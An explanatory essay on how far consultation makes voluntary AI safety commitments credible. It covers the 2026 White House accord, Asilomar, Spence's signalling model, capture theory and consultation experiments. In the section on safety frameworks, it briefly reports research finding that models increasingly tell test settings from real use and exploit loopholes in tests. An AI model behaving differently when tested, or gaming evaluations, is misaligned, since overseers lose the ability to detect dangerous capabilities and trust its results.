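# Stakeholder consultation and the credibility of voluntary industry safety commitments

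## What voluntary codes, consultation and credibility are

A voluntary code is a set of rules that a profession, an industry or a single company adopts without being legally required to. Doctors, chemical manufacturers, film studios and molecular biologists have all written such codes, and since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have written them too. The people who write a code are usually the people it restricts, and everyone else has to decide how far to believe them, often with no way to check.

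On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump, promising internal safety controls with internal and external checks on them. The accord has no legal force, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* noted. A day later, Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, summarised the account of Politico's sources, who called Zuckerberg the chief architect and said that Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials had helped to shape the text. The sources are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment. If the sources are right, the drafting took about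 a week, which left very little time to consult the public.

Whether this is a reason to doubt the accord depends a good deal on what the doubter thinks is in doubt.

### Who writes codes, and how close they come to law

A professional body, such as a medical association or an engineering institution, writes rules for individuals. It has power over them because it controls membership or, where the law gives it that job, the licence to practise, which a doctor needs in order to work. Some professional regulators also have lay members (people from outside the profession) on their boards and disciplinary panels.

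An industry association writes its code for competing firms. The drafters know that a firm can usually resign, which pulls the text toward what the least willing member will accept. A single company has no other firms to satisfy, so it can write in much more detail about its own products and change the text whenever it likes. The White House accord is a joint pledge, a text of voluntary commitments that several AI companies sign, usually at a government's invitation. It resembles an association's code, except that no association can admit or expel signatories.

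Codes also differ in how much the state is involved. In self-regulation, the people or firms to whom the rules apply make and enforce them. In co-regulation, which falls between self-regulation and ordinary law, a public authority supervises that work or backs it with legal penalties.

American officials were considering two options from this range in August 2026, according to *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a summary of Politico's reporting in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. One was a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) that would test advanced AI models for security risks before release. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member stockbroking firms under a government agency's supervision. The other, looser option was modelled on the Motion Picture Association, the film studios'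 trade association, whose age ratings have no legal force.

The accord is closer to the film studios' model of self-regulation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the outcome as the United States sticking to a self-regulatory framework. The government still supervises the companies lightly, without penalties. In December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates for the first steps (CNA, 2026).

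### Degrees of consultation

A stakeholder is anyone the code affects or who has relevant knowledge, inside the industry or outside it. Drafters can involve stakeholders to very different degrees:

- **None.** The drafters write the text and publish it.
- **Private expert review.** The drafters send a draft to people they have picked. Outsiders may learn the reviewers' names and seldom learn what they wrote.
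- **An advisory committee.** A group with a known membership gives advice, usually over a longer period, and the drafters remain free to reject it.
- **An open call for comments, with published replies.** Anyone may write in. The drafters then publish the comments and explain what they did about them. American federal agencies work roughly this way when they make regulations.
- **Seats with a vote.** Outsiders sit on the body that adopts the text and can amend or, with enough votes, block it. Lay members of a professional regulator's board are in this position.

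Consultation is closed when the drafters choose whom to hear, as with private review and advisory committees, and open when anyone may reply to a call. The order of the list is only a rough guide to influence. An advisory committee that publishes its advice can embarrass a drafter who ignores it, while a company can hold an open call, receive many replies and change nothing. Even a vote means little if the industry picks the voters. This failure is usually called capture, the control of a rule-making body by the interests it exists to restrain.

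Closed consultation can be very broad. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), surveys evidence and sets no rules, but it describes its procedure unusually fully. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. About thirty civil society groups and eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, supplied reviewers. The writers considered the feedback, used it "where appropriate" and kept full discretion over the content. None of the well over one hundred people consulted had a vote, which is probably right for a scientific survey but would be more debatable for a code that decides how much danger other people must accept.

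Which outsiders take part also matters, because independent experts and the public contribute different things. Experts can tell a company that its test for a dangerous capability does not measure that capability, or that a safeguard will fail against a competent attacker. Few members of the public can do this, but they can say which risks they are willing to bear and for what benefit, a question on which experts have no special authority. People who live with a technology also often know facts about it that specialists have missed. Expertise does not make someone independent. A company's own safety researchers may know more about its models than anyone else, but they are not independent because they work for the company.

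### Three questions inside the word "credible"

People who call a code credible, or deny that it is, may have any of three questions in mind.

Whether a promise will be kept depends on what those who made it lose by breaking it and on whether anyone would notice. A company can engage an outside organisation, called an external auditor, to check whether it does what it has promised. An AI company can also use an embedded evaluator, who comes from outside but works within the company with continuing access to its models and staff.

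A voluntary commitment can be so modest that keeping it changes little. For example, the accord's signatories agreed, among other things, to meet regularly to set standards, and they can keep that promise by holding meetings even if no standards result.

Legitimacy means that the people affected by a rule accept that its makers had the right to make it.

Credibility in the strict sense is the degree to which outsiders have good reason to believe that a promise will be kept and would achieve its aim. Legitimacy is a different property, and people arguing about voluntary codes go wrong when they treat evidence about one as settling the other.

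Zuckerberg's reported role has little bearing on whether Meta will keep its word, since a company might well be readier to follow rules it wrote than rules imposed on it. It gives some reason to be careful in judging whether the commitments are sufficient, because a drafter has an interest in terms his own firm can meet cheaply. It matters most for standing, because the people who would suffer from an AI accident had no part in the choice.

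The rules that molecular biologists made for themselves in the 1970s show how much the answers can differ. Biologists had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences publicly called for a halt to a large class of these experiments. No law required any laboratory to stop. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society called such a moratorium on basic research unprecedented, "but it worked".

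The following February, scientists in the field met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should come after the pause. According to Time's *Doomsday*, 134 scientists, a handful of lawyers and 18 reporters attended. The scientists voted to continue the ban on the most worrying experiments and to press the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much of American biomedical research, to set safety levels for different kinds of work. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria so disabled that they could not survive outside a test tube. The scientists knew the subject and their rules were demanding, but by Time's account they alarmed the public when they thought they had calmed it. Newspapers that had ignored the subject ran scare headlines, and within two months Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings.

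The dispute then reached Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the mayor tried to halt the research at Harvard. At the city council's request, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suspended some of the work while an eight-member citizens' review board studied it. The board recommended that the city adopt the NIH guidelines as an ordinance, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The council did so, with standards that Time described as only slightly stricter than the NIH's. Kennedy's bill for a federal commission on biology died in a House committee.

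The biologists kept their promise, but many members of the public still did not accept that the decision was theirs to make. Citizens then examined the rules for six months and changed little except who had made the decision. This is decent evidence that the biologists' lack of standing to decide was a large part of the problem. However, it comes from one city, and the six months of study may simply have reassured people who feared the bacteria and cared little who wrote the rules. No outbreak followed, and the NIH later loosened its guidelines, but that is consistent both with strong rules and with a hazard that was small from the start.

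There is a respectable case for letting experts act first. The legal scholar Dworkin, in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, a commentary on Asilomar, argued that ordinary legal institutions cannot cope with rapid scientific advance: they learn of a development only after it has happened, they cannot control what other countries do, and they cannot stop people bent on misuse. The point about lateness is strong, and the 1974 pause illustrates it well, since no legislature could have acted as fast. But voluntary codes cannot stop people bent on misuse either, because those people will not sign them.

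A rule-writer's standing arguably matters little for safety rules about means, such as how to disable a bacterium, because a sufficient rule works if people follow it, whoever wrote it. This argument is much weaker for rules that set how large a risk is acceptable and who will bear it. Nobody can judge whether such a rule is sufficient until someone has chosen the acceptable level of risk, and the dispute is over who should choose it. AI companies' codes contain both kinds of rule, often in the same paragraph.

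### Frontier models and safety frameworks

Bengio and colleagues use "general-purpose AI" to mean models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text or producing images. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier AI developer is a company that builds such models. Developers cannot confidently predict a model's abilities from its design. They have to train the model and then test it, so a rule about dangerous abilities has to specify what happens when a test finds one.

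A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The core of a framework is a promise that if a model crosses a stated threshold, the company will take a stated step before it goes further.

One such threshold concerns biological weapons. The developer asks whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in making one, and has specialists test the model before release. In 2025 several companies found that their tests could not rule this out, and they released the models with additional safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May of that year, it added filters to block dangerous biological and chemical answers and tightened security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained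 model. Anthropic took these steps because it could not rule out the risk, although nobody had shown that the model could help a novice build a weapon.

A company can follow a framework of this kind exactly and still never apply the safeguard it promised, if its tests miss the dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues reported that such a capability could go undetected before release because models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

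### The main AI commitments, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023.** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make a joint pledge at the White House, which includes internal and external testing of models before release.
- **September 2023.** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework.
- **December 2023.** OpenAI publishes the first version of its own, the Preparedness Framework.
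- **May 2024.** Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. In the same month sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promise to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.
- **July 2025.** The European Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies choose whether to sign it, and signing gives them a way to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, which makes this a case of co-regulation.
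- **September 2026.** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **December 2026.** The accord's signatories and the Trump administration set the first dates for carrying it out, December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027.

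## How consultation could make a code more believable, and where it fails

If the press accounts of the White House accord are right, a handful of executives and officials settled its text in about a week. People who distrust it for that reason assume that other participants would have added something. Economists, psychologists and regulation scholars have developed at least five ideas of what that would be, and some could be right even if others are wrong. A consultation can improve a code's content without making any company more likely to obey it, and it can also leave the public satisfied with a code that does nothing.

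### Knowledge the drafters lack

The most obvious reason to consult stakeholders is that they know things the drafters do not. *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making* (Beyers and Arras, 2020) connects this reason with deliberative democratic theory, which holds that stakeholders' input makes a government agency better at solving the problem, partly because officials have to hear views they would not have looked for. This is relevant to whether a code's commitments would be enough if companies kept them, but it has little bearing on whether companies will keep them.

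Companies and governments need different knowledge from outsiders when they draft rules. Reiss (2012), writing about close relations between regulators and industry, argued that industry can help regulators limit unintended consequences. Officials need that help because they do not run the factories. A company that writes its own code already knows its product, so the useful contributions will mostly come from people who know what happens outside the company. Suppose an AI developer is deciding how much biological advice its model may give. The harm an attacker could do depends in part on how fast hospitals would recognise an unusual outbreak, and hospital managers know more about that than AI developers do.

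An open call may miss people with awkward facts. Beyers and Arras point out that stakeholders decide for themselves whether to reply, so an open call does not guarantee varied replies. An advisory committee is smaller and closed, but its organiser can choose members with different interests and have them argue with one another. It can therefore bring in a wider range of knowledge than an open call. However, the organiser can also leave out someone whose facts are unwelcome.

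A good comment helps only if someone drafting the code can recognise that it is good. A company with no epidemiologists may be unable to tell a decisive objection about outbreaks from a confused one, and will probably ignore both.

### Consultation as a signal of sincerity

A company that intends to keep its promises can publish the same words as one that does not. Economists call this a signalling problem, after *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which studied employers who could not tell good applicants from bad ones. In its worked example, one group of workers produces half as much as the other. Schooling does not change what either group produces, but the less productive group must spend twice as much money and effort to get the same amount of it.

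Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Qualifying raises any worker's wage by 1, but it costs a less productive worker y\* and a more productive worker only y\*/2. For any y\* between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers qualify, so schooling identifies them without having taught them anything. If schooling cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

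Consultation can work like schooling in this example, with sincere authors in the place of the productive workers. How much an observer should learn from it follows from Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief when evidence arrives:

P(sincere, given that the author consulted) = P(sincere) × P(consults, if sincere) ÷ P(consults)

These figures are illustrative, not estimates of how real companies behave. If 50 of 100 companies that write codes are sincere, an observer starts with a 50% belief that any one of them is sincere. If 80% of the sincere companies and 60% of the insincere ones consult, then 40 sincere and 30 insincere companies do so, and the probability that a company that consults is sincere is 40/70, or 57%. If the process is so demanding that only 60% of the sincere companies and 10% of the insincere ones complete it, the numbers are 30 and 5, and the probability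 rises to 30/35, or 86%.

The same counting applies to authors who do not consult. In the cheap case, there are 10 sincere and 20 insincere authors in this group, so the chance that one of them is sincere is 33%. In the costly case, there are 20 sincere and 45 insincere authors, so the chance is 31%.

| Illustrative case | Sincere authors who consult | Insincere authors who consult | Belief if the author consults | Belief if the author does not |
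|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap consultation | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Costly consultation | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Emergency, when few have time | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |

When consultation is easy, doing it raises belief in a code by only 7 points, while skipping it lowers belief by 17. So a critic can reasonably hold the lack of any consultation against a code and still be unimpressed when a company opens a comments page. In an emergency, almost nobody has time to consult, so failing to do so is little evidence against a code, and belief barely changes. Whether the White House accord belongs in the emergency row depends on whether the haste was necessary.

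To make a code more believable, consultation has to be harder on insincere authors than on sincere ones. Spending money on it is not enough, because a large AI company can pay for any number of meetings whatever its intentions. An obligation to publish every serious objection with a reply is a better candidate. An author who means to keep the code loses little by closing a loophole a critic finds, whereas one who was counting on the loophole must give it up or defend it in public. Giving outsiders a vote has the same effect, but more strongly. Delay is a poor test of sincerity because, in a fast race, it hurts a sincere company about as much as an insincere one.

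Spence's example also suggests a limit to how much consultation is worth demanding. Any y\* between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly, so raising it within that range makes the better workers get more education without giving the employer any new information. If insincere authors give up after three months of public questioning, a second year of it burdens the sincere ones without making their code more believable.

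He also restricted the model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, and remarked that reputation serves the same purpose for more prominent participants as signalling costs do for these people. Frontier AI developers are highly prominent. They publish and revise their codes in front of the same governments and journalists, who can see which promises they have kept or broken. That record is probably better evidence than whether they consulted.

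A signal can also be informative about one quality and useless for judging another, as Spence noted for different kinds of job. Consultation might show that a company's current leaders are sincere, but it is much weaker evidence of what they will do in two years if a competitor is ahead of them.

### Outsiders who would notice a breach

People who have argued over a clause know what it requires, and some of them will check whether it is followed. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts two ways for the United States Congress to supervise federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for misconduct itself, while in "fire alarm" oversight it sets up procedures for affected people to complain and steps in when they do. Beyers and Arras apply the idea to consultation. They argue that stakeholders who take part gather information about an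 agency and pass it on to journalists and the public, which makes the agency easier to hold to account.

A simple calculation shows why this could matter for a voluntary code. A company that looks only at its own costs and benefits keeps a promise when

cost of keeping it < chance of detection × loss on detection

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that keeping the promise costs the company 100 and a detected breach costs it 300 in lost customers, legal trouble or staff who leave. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss from a breach is 60, so the company breaks its promise. If informed outsiders raise the chance to 50%, the expected loss is 150, so the company keeps it, even though it is just as selfish as before and the penalty is the same size. The company does better by keeping its promise whenever the chance of detection is above one in three.

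The fire-alarm route depends on outsiders being able to detect a breach. Anyone can check whether a company published a safety framework on time, but only insiders can observe whether it properly ran a promised test on an unreleased model. Six months spent commenting on the draft does not change this. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long disagreement over the same difficulty in government. Some scholars assume that expert officials will use what they know to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up, while others point to how much oversight legislators carry out. For a code about activities inside a company, the pessimists have the better case unless someone independent has access. Even then, reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements may be unable to raise an alarm about a breach they have seen.

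Somebody must also respond to the alarm, as Congress can by cutting an agency's budget or rewriting its powers. If nobody punishes a company for breaching a voluntary code, the company loses little when a breach is detected. In the example, a loss below 100 would leave the company better off breaking its promise even if detection were certain. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) addresses this problem by proposing "tripartism", in which a public interest group joins the government regulator and the firm as a third party. The group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. An AI company could give outsiders the information and a place in negotiations by itself, but the right to sue would require a contract or a law.

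Consultation can even make cheating more attractive. Suppose critics persuade the drafters to adopt a stricter rule that costs 160 to follow. With detection at 50% and a loss of 300, the expected loss from a breach is still 150, so the company goes back to cheating. Ayres and Braithwaite report the standard economists' argument that, beyond some point, tougher rules reduce compliance and leave the environment or consumers less protected. They think this argument is too static, because a regulator that can escalate its penalties changes the firm's calculation. But the problem remains for a voluntary code if consultation raises the standard while monitoring and penalties stay the same.

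The formula leaves out many of the reasons people comply with rules. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of research on fair procedures, MacCoun (2005) reports that the correlation between legal sanctions and compliance with the law is surprisingly weak. People also obey because they think a rule is right or because those around them obey it. Some AI companies will presumably keep some promises that a purely self-interested company would break. Outsiders cannot easily tell in advance which ones, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite recommend appealing to a firm's sense of responsibility first and keeping penalties in reserve.

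### Terms that suit the people who wrote them

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. Later writers called this capture. He thought protection from new competitors was what industries most wanted from the state. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served a single railway station, and so did not compete with the railway, but only 7,000 for trucks that served two or more, a difference that is hard to explain as a way of protecting the roads.

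Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, explain why the public does not vote such rules down. A rule may be worth a great deal to each of a few firms while costing each member of the public a little, so the firms organise and the public does not notice. They also think Stigler overstated his case. Industries have fought and lost against many environmental rules, and his statistical evidence on trucks also fits an innocent explanation, because thinly populated states had both longer rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. Stigler assumed that what is good for an industry is bad for the public, but a rule can sometimes serve both.

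In self-regulation, the industry writes its own rules. Outsiders who take part can object to terms that suit the drafters. They might notice, for example, that a code exempts every product already on sale, or that it requires an expensive testing department that the large signatories already have and a new competitor could not afford. They can also ask why a threshold is set just above what current products can do. If the drafters listen, the code is more likely to be sufficient.

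However, the imbalance that Stigler described also affects who takes part in consultations. Beyers and Arras note research showing that consultations mostly mobilise specialised business interests, so a consultation meant to restrain an industry may instead increase that industry's influence. They also describe co-optation, in which stakeholders closely involved in a decision become less likely to oppose it later. This undermines the fire alarm, because a campaign group that helped to write a code has its own reputation invested in the code's success.

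Ayres and Braithwaite found the same tension in the relations between inspectors and firms. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky, found more cooperative enforcement where an agency dealt with few firms in a single industry, where the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and where many inspectors had worked in the industry. Those conditions let people build the trust that solves problems, but they also let inspectors become too lenient or take bribes. Agencies have traditionally responded by rotating their inspectors, which destroys much of the trust. Someone advising a few AI companies over several years would be in much the same position as those inspectors.

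Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for the watcher's seat. If other groups can replace one that has grown too friendly, and its members can vote out their own representative, the fear of replacement should keep it honest, much as the threat of a new competitor can keep a monopolist's prices down. They accept that the watcher may have selfish motives, and suggest that an association of car rental firms might be the best body to defend the public interest in well-made cars. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, finds them too optimistic about the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. The objection seems particularly serious for AI, because an organisation that tests unreleased models needs the companies' permission for access, and has a reason to keep its criticism mild if it wants to be invited back.

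### Feeling heard

These four mechanisms work by changing the code or what people know about it. A fifth changes how people feel about the decision. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker studied how people judge ways of settling disputes. They distinguished decision control, the power to shape the outcome, from process control, the power to present evidence and arguments. They found that people care a good deal about process control even after giving up the decision to somebody else. A consultation divides control in the same way, since stakeholders may speak and the drafters decide.

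Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted to be heard because it improved their chances of a good result. The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind later argued that how people are treated matters in itself, because people take a respectful hearing by a neutral and trustworthy authority as a sign that they count as members of the group. MacCoun describes a New Jersey court programme that fits their account. In the 1980s the state began sending small car accident claims to arbitration, expecting to save time. Instead, the share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because people who would have settled now wanted the hearing. They most often said they wanted to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning.

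A fair hearing gives a code legitimacy. It may also improve compliance if it makes companies more willing to obey, although MacCoun reports mixed results for business executives. It does not show that the code is strict enough. People can feel well treated by a process that produced a bad rule, and MacCoun warns that the desire for voice and respect leaves them open to manipulation and exploitation.

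On a rival account, which Beyers and Arras call output-oriented legitimacy, people judge a rule mainly by whether it solves the problem and fits their political views, and care less about who took part in making it. Someone who thinks a company should not be building a dangerous system at all is unlikely to be persuaded by good consultation about how to build it. Experiments on acceptance give this account some support.

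### Consultation for show

A consultation is for show when its organisers have settled everything that matters beforehand and do not intend to change it. In the case above where consulting takes little effort, it raises an observer's belief in the author's sincerity from 50% to 57%, while not consulting lowers it to 33%. An insincere author can avoid that drop by putting up a web page. Participants may feel heard, and the company can later answer critics by listing the organisations it met.

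If enough insincere authors also consult, consultation stops being a signal of sincerity. When 80% of sincere authors and 80% of insincere ones consult, the estimated chance that an author who consults is sincere stays at 50%. Sincere authors then have to do something more demanding to stand out. Stakeholders lose too, because writing a serious reply takes weeks that a small organisation could have spent on something else. Beyers and Arras warn that participation can frustrate citizens who conclude that they have little influence or that the drafters listen only to business.

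Outsiders can use the timing and scope of a consultation to judge whether it could have changed the code. Comments are unlikely to alter a rule after the company has built its product around it. Organisers who ask how to word a safeguard, but never whether it is strong enough, have kept the important decision for themselves. The most useful evidence is a comparison of the draft with the final text, which can show whether the drafters accepted any change that went against their interests. This requires them to publish both versions and the comments, which they usually don't do after a private review.

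Drafters may leave a text unchanged after consultation without acting in bad faith. The comments may have been poor, or the first version may already have dealt with the objections. Ayres and Braithwaite expect the possibility of a campaign by consumer groups to make regulators and firms take more care of consumers' interests. Likewise, drafters who expect hard public questions may write a better first version, and the consultation will then appear to have achieved nothing because the improvement came before the comments.

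### The case for a small drafting group

The usual reason to keep a drafting group small is speed, and the biologists' pause of 1974 shows how strong that reason can be. Public procedure also adds measurable costs in ordinary regulation. Stigler cites a finding that natural gas sold across American state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative burden of federal reviews, including delay. If a model that could help attackers is weeks from release, adopting a decent rule now is better than waiting until next year for an excellent one.

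This justifies a quick first version but is a weak reason for never consulting. Authors can adopt an interim rule with an expiry date and take comments while it is in force. The White House accord's first implementation dates fell three and four months after the signing, so a comment period of several weeks would have fitted in between. The signatories could reply that the chance to get six rivals to agree might not have lasted that long. That may well be true, but it is an argument about politics and does not explain why they could not consult after signing.

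Technical competence is a better reason to let specialists write some clauses than others. People who do not understand how a test works may demand one that is easy to explain but measures nothing. Reiss's point about unintended consequences applies here, although she treats it as an empirical question when closeness to industry serves the public and when it undermines it. Specialists' technical competence does not extend to deciding how much risk is acceptable, so an organiser can divide the work. The public can say, for instance, whether a company that cannot measure a risk should go ahead or wait, and specialists can then turn the answers into thresholds and tests.

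The same division addresses much of the worry about dangerous information. A company would help the people it wants to stop if it published the exact questions it uses to test whether its models assist with biological weapons, or the known weaknesses of its filters. People don't need those details to form an opinion about acceptable risk. Vetted independent specialists can read the restricted material and publish their conclusions without revealing it. But someone outside the company should have a say in what stays restricted, because the company has an incentive to label embarrassing facts as dangerous.

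The division has a weak point in the step from the public's answer to the technical threshold. If people say they would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe, but specialists' estimates of a model's risk differ by a factor of ten, a company can choose the estimate that lets it proceed and claim public support. Asking people how cautious to be when experts disagree would help somewhat. But much would still depend on the specialists' judgment, so their independence matters at least as much as the breadth of the public consultation.

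Finally, involving many participants can dilute a code. For enforcing existing rules, Ayres and Braithwaite prefer to involve a single public interest group rather than "a babble of many conflicting voices talking past each other", but they say that one group would be too narrow a basis for making the rules.

Dilution comes mainly from vetoes. If each party independently has a 90% chance of accepting a demanding clause, six parties who must all agree will accept it 53% of the time, and twenty will do so only 12% of the time. Companies in a joint pledge already hold vetoes, since any of them can refuse to sign. If six companies consult fourteen outsiders who can comment but not block, the chance stays at 53% unless the outsiders' arguments change a company's mind.

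## What experiments show about consultation and public acceptance

A driver can think that the town council ran a fair consultation about closing a road and still want the road open. Political scientists who study legitimacy distinguish procedure acceptance, which is approval of how officials reached a decision, from decision acceptance, which is approval of the decision itself. Those who write a safety code would like both. Experiments find fairly consistently that consultation raises procedure acceptance, but they conflict on whether it raises decision acceptance.

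In most of these experiments, researchers write several versions of a short account of a decision, changing who took part in it, and give each participant one version. Because they assign the versions at random, if people who read about a consultation give higher ratings, the consultation is very probably the reason.

### Plastic packaging in Belgium

Beyers and Arras used this method to compare open and closed consultation. They wrote several versions of a newspaper article in which the European Environment Agency proposed that all food should come in organic packaging instead of conventional plastic. The agency has no power to make such a rule, and participants learned afterwards that the story was fictitious. The versions described the same environmental benefit and the same costs to industry and shoppers, and differed only in whom the agency had consulted.

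The participants were 2,138 members of a Belgian citizen panel and 228 leaders of companies in food processing, packaging, retail and hospitality. They answered three questions about the procedure, including how fair it was, and three about the ban on plastic, including how acceptable they found it given the costs. The table shows Beyers and Arras's estimates of average acceptance of the procedure for each version, on a scale from 0 to 1.

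| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| A committee of both | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Anyone who answered a public call | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Citizens rated a business-only committee no higher than no consultation at all. Company leaders saw no reliable difference between a committee of citizen groups and no consultation. So both discounted a consultation that left their own side out, but both rated a mixed committee highest.

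Among citizens, the mixed committee clearly did better than the open call, which Beyers and Arras had expected to do best. Among company leaders, the gap was small enough to be chance, with only 40 to 49 of them reading each version. One plausible reason for the committee's lead is that readers know who sits on a committee, but not who replied to an open call. Belgians are also used to organised interests negotiating policy with one another, so the ranking might be different in Britain or the United States. If it carries over to AI, a company would win more approval with a small panel that visibly includes its critics than with a comments page.

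These effects are moderate. Even the best arrangement brought citizens only to the middle of the scale, and the differences between arrangements accounted for about 7% of the variation in their answers.

The 0.35 for "nobody" also has a limit: it measures reactions to an exclusion that readers were told about, and many people who hear about a real code never learn who wrote it. In a pilot, Beyers and Arras used an article that reported the ban without mentioning consultation, and many readers complained that they could not judge a procedure they knew nothing about. The final version therefore stated explicitly that neither business nor consumer groups had taken part.

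### Liking the procedure and liking the ban

No form of consultation made a detectable difference to either group's opinion of the ban itself, which averaged 0.71 among citizens and 0.61 among company leaders. Opinions had room to improve, since 40% of the citizens and 63% of the company leaders either disapproved of the ban or supported it only weakly.

Beyers and Arras then looked for an indirect effect. Citizens who approved of the procedure also tended to approve of the ban, and this link was strongest among right-wing citizens, who tend to dislike regulation. At the far right of the political scale, predicted acceptance of the ban was 0.36 for the third of citizens with the lowest opinion of the procedure and 0.80 for the third with the highest. At the far left, it was 0.72 and 0.91. Company leaders showed no such pattern, but there were too few of them to rule one out.

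A good procedure appears to reconcile people to a rule they would otherwise oppose, but Beyers and Arras warn against treating the link as cause and effect. Views of the procedure were not randomly assigned, and people who like a ban may judge the process that produced it more favorably. If the effect is real, it would be very useful to anyone writing a code, because opponents are the people they most need to win over.

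Their own figures suggest that the warning matters. Compared with no consultation, the mixed committee raised citizens' procedure acceptance by 0.16. Across all citizens, moving from the bottom to the top of the procedure scale went with a rise of about 0.5 in acceptance of the ban. If approving of the procedure caused approval of the ban at that rate, the mixed committee should have raised acceptance of the ban by

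0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08

The measured change was 0.00, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of 0.02, so an increase of 0.08 would have been easy to see. An opposite effect might have cancelled such an increase, but it seems more likely that most of the link arises because people who like the ban therefore like the procedure. A small effect among right-wing citizens alone could still exist without showing up in the average.

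This fits the earlier experiments that Beyers and Arras review, in which people read about decisions made by city councils, expert agencies or referendums. Participants preferred some results to others whatever the procedure. Experiments on openness had mixed results. Explaining the reasons for a policy sometimes helped, while giving details of how officials had reached it did little and occasionally made opinions worse.

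### When one side outnumbers the other

In practice, consultation is more often lopsided than absent. Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, studied lopsided consultation with conjoint experiments, in which researchers vary several features of a story independently and at random to isolate the average effect of each. They surveyed 3,048 people in the United Kingdom, 3,179 in the United States and 3,130 in Germany.

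Each person read about two decisions by their national parliament, one on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and one on limiting the sugar in drinks. The accounts differed in whether the evidence at a hearing came from equal numbers of business and "cause" groups (environmental or consumer organisations), more of one than the other, or neither. They also differed in what parliament decided, which groups got what they wanted, and what most of the public thought. Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, whether the process was fair, whether it was democratic, and whether policy makers had considered the views of everyone relevant.

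Hearings balanced between business groups and cause groups received the highest ratings. Compared with a balanced hearing, ratings were 0.95 points lower when neither type of group was invited, 0.49 lower when business groups outnumbered cause groups, and 0.33 lower when cause groups outnumbered business groups. Having more business groups therefore removed about half of the benefit of a balanced hearing, and having more cause groups removed about a third.

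Respondents who strongly favoured what parliament did gave ratings about 0.65 points higher than those who strongly opposed it, a smaller difference than the effect of inviting both sides instead of neither. This comparison is somewhat tilted towards consultation because the questions were about the process. The statement about considering everyone's views also nearly describes what respondents had just read, though Rasmussen and Reher obtained similar estimates when they analysed the three statements separately.

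Parliament generally could not repair the damage to legitimacy from an unbalanced hearing by giving the outnumbered side what it wanted, although Rasmussen and Reher had expected that it could. When both sides got their preferred policy, a business-dominated hearing lowered legitimacy by 0.50 points. When only the cause groups did, the loss was 0.40 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When only business got its preferred policy, the loss grew to 0.63 points, a statistically significant increase. Rasmussen and Reher point to the same pattern in research on gender and race: people rate a process as less fair when an all-male panel adopts a feminist policy, or when few black people took part in a decision that favours them.

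A strict safety code that a company writes in private may still protect people, but even a good code does not seem to make them approve of how the company wrote it.

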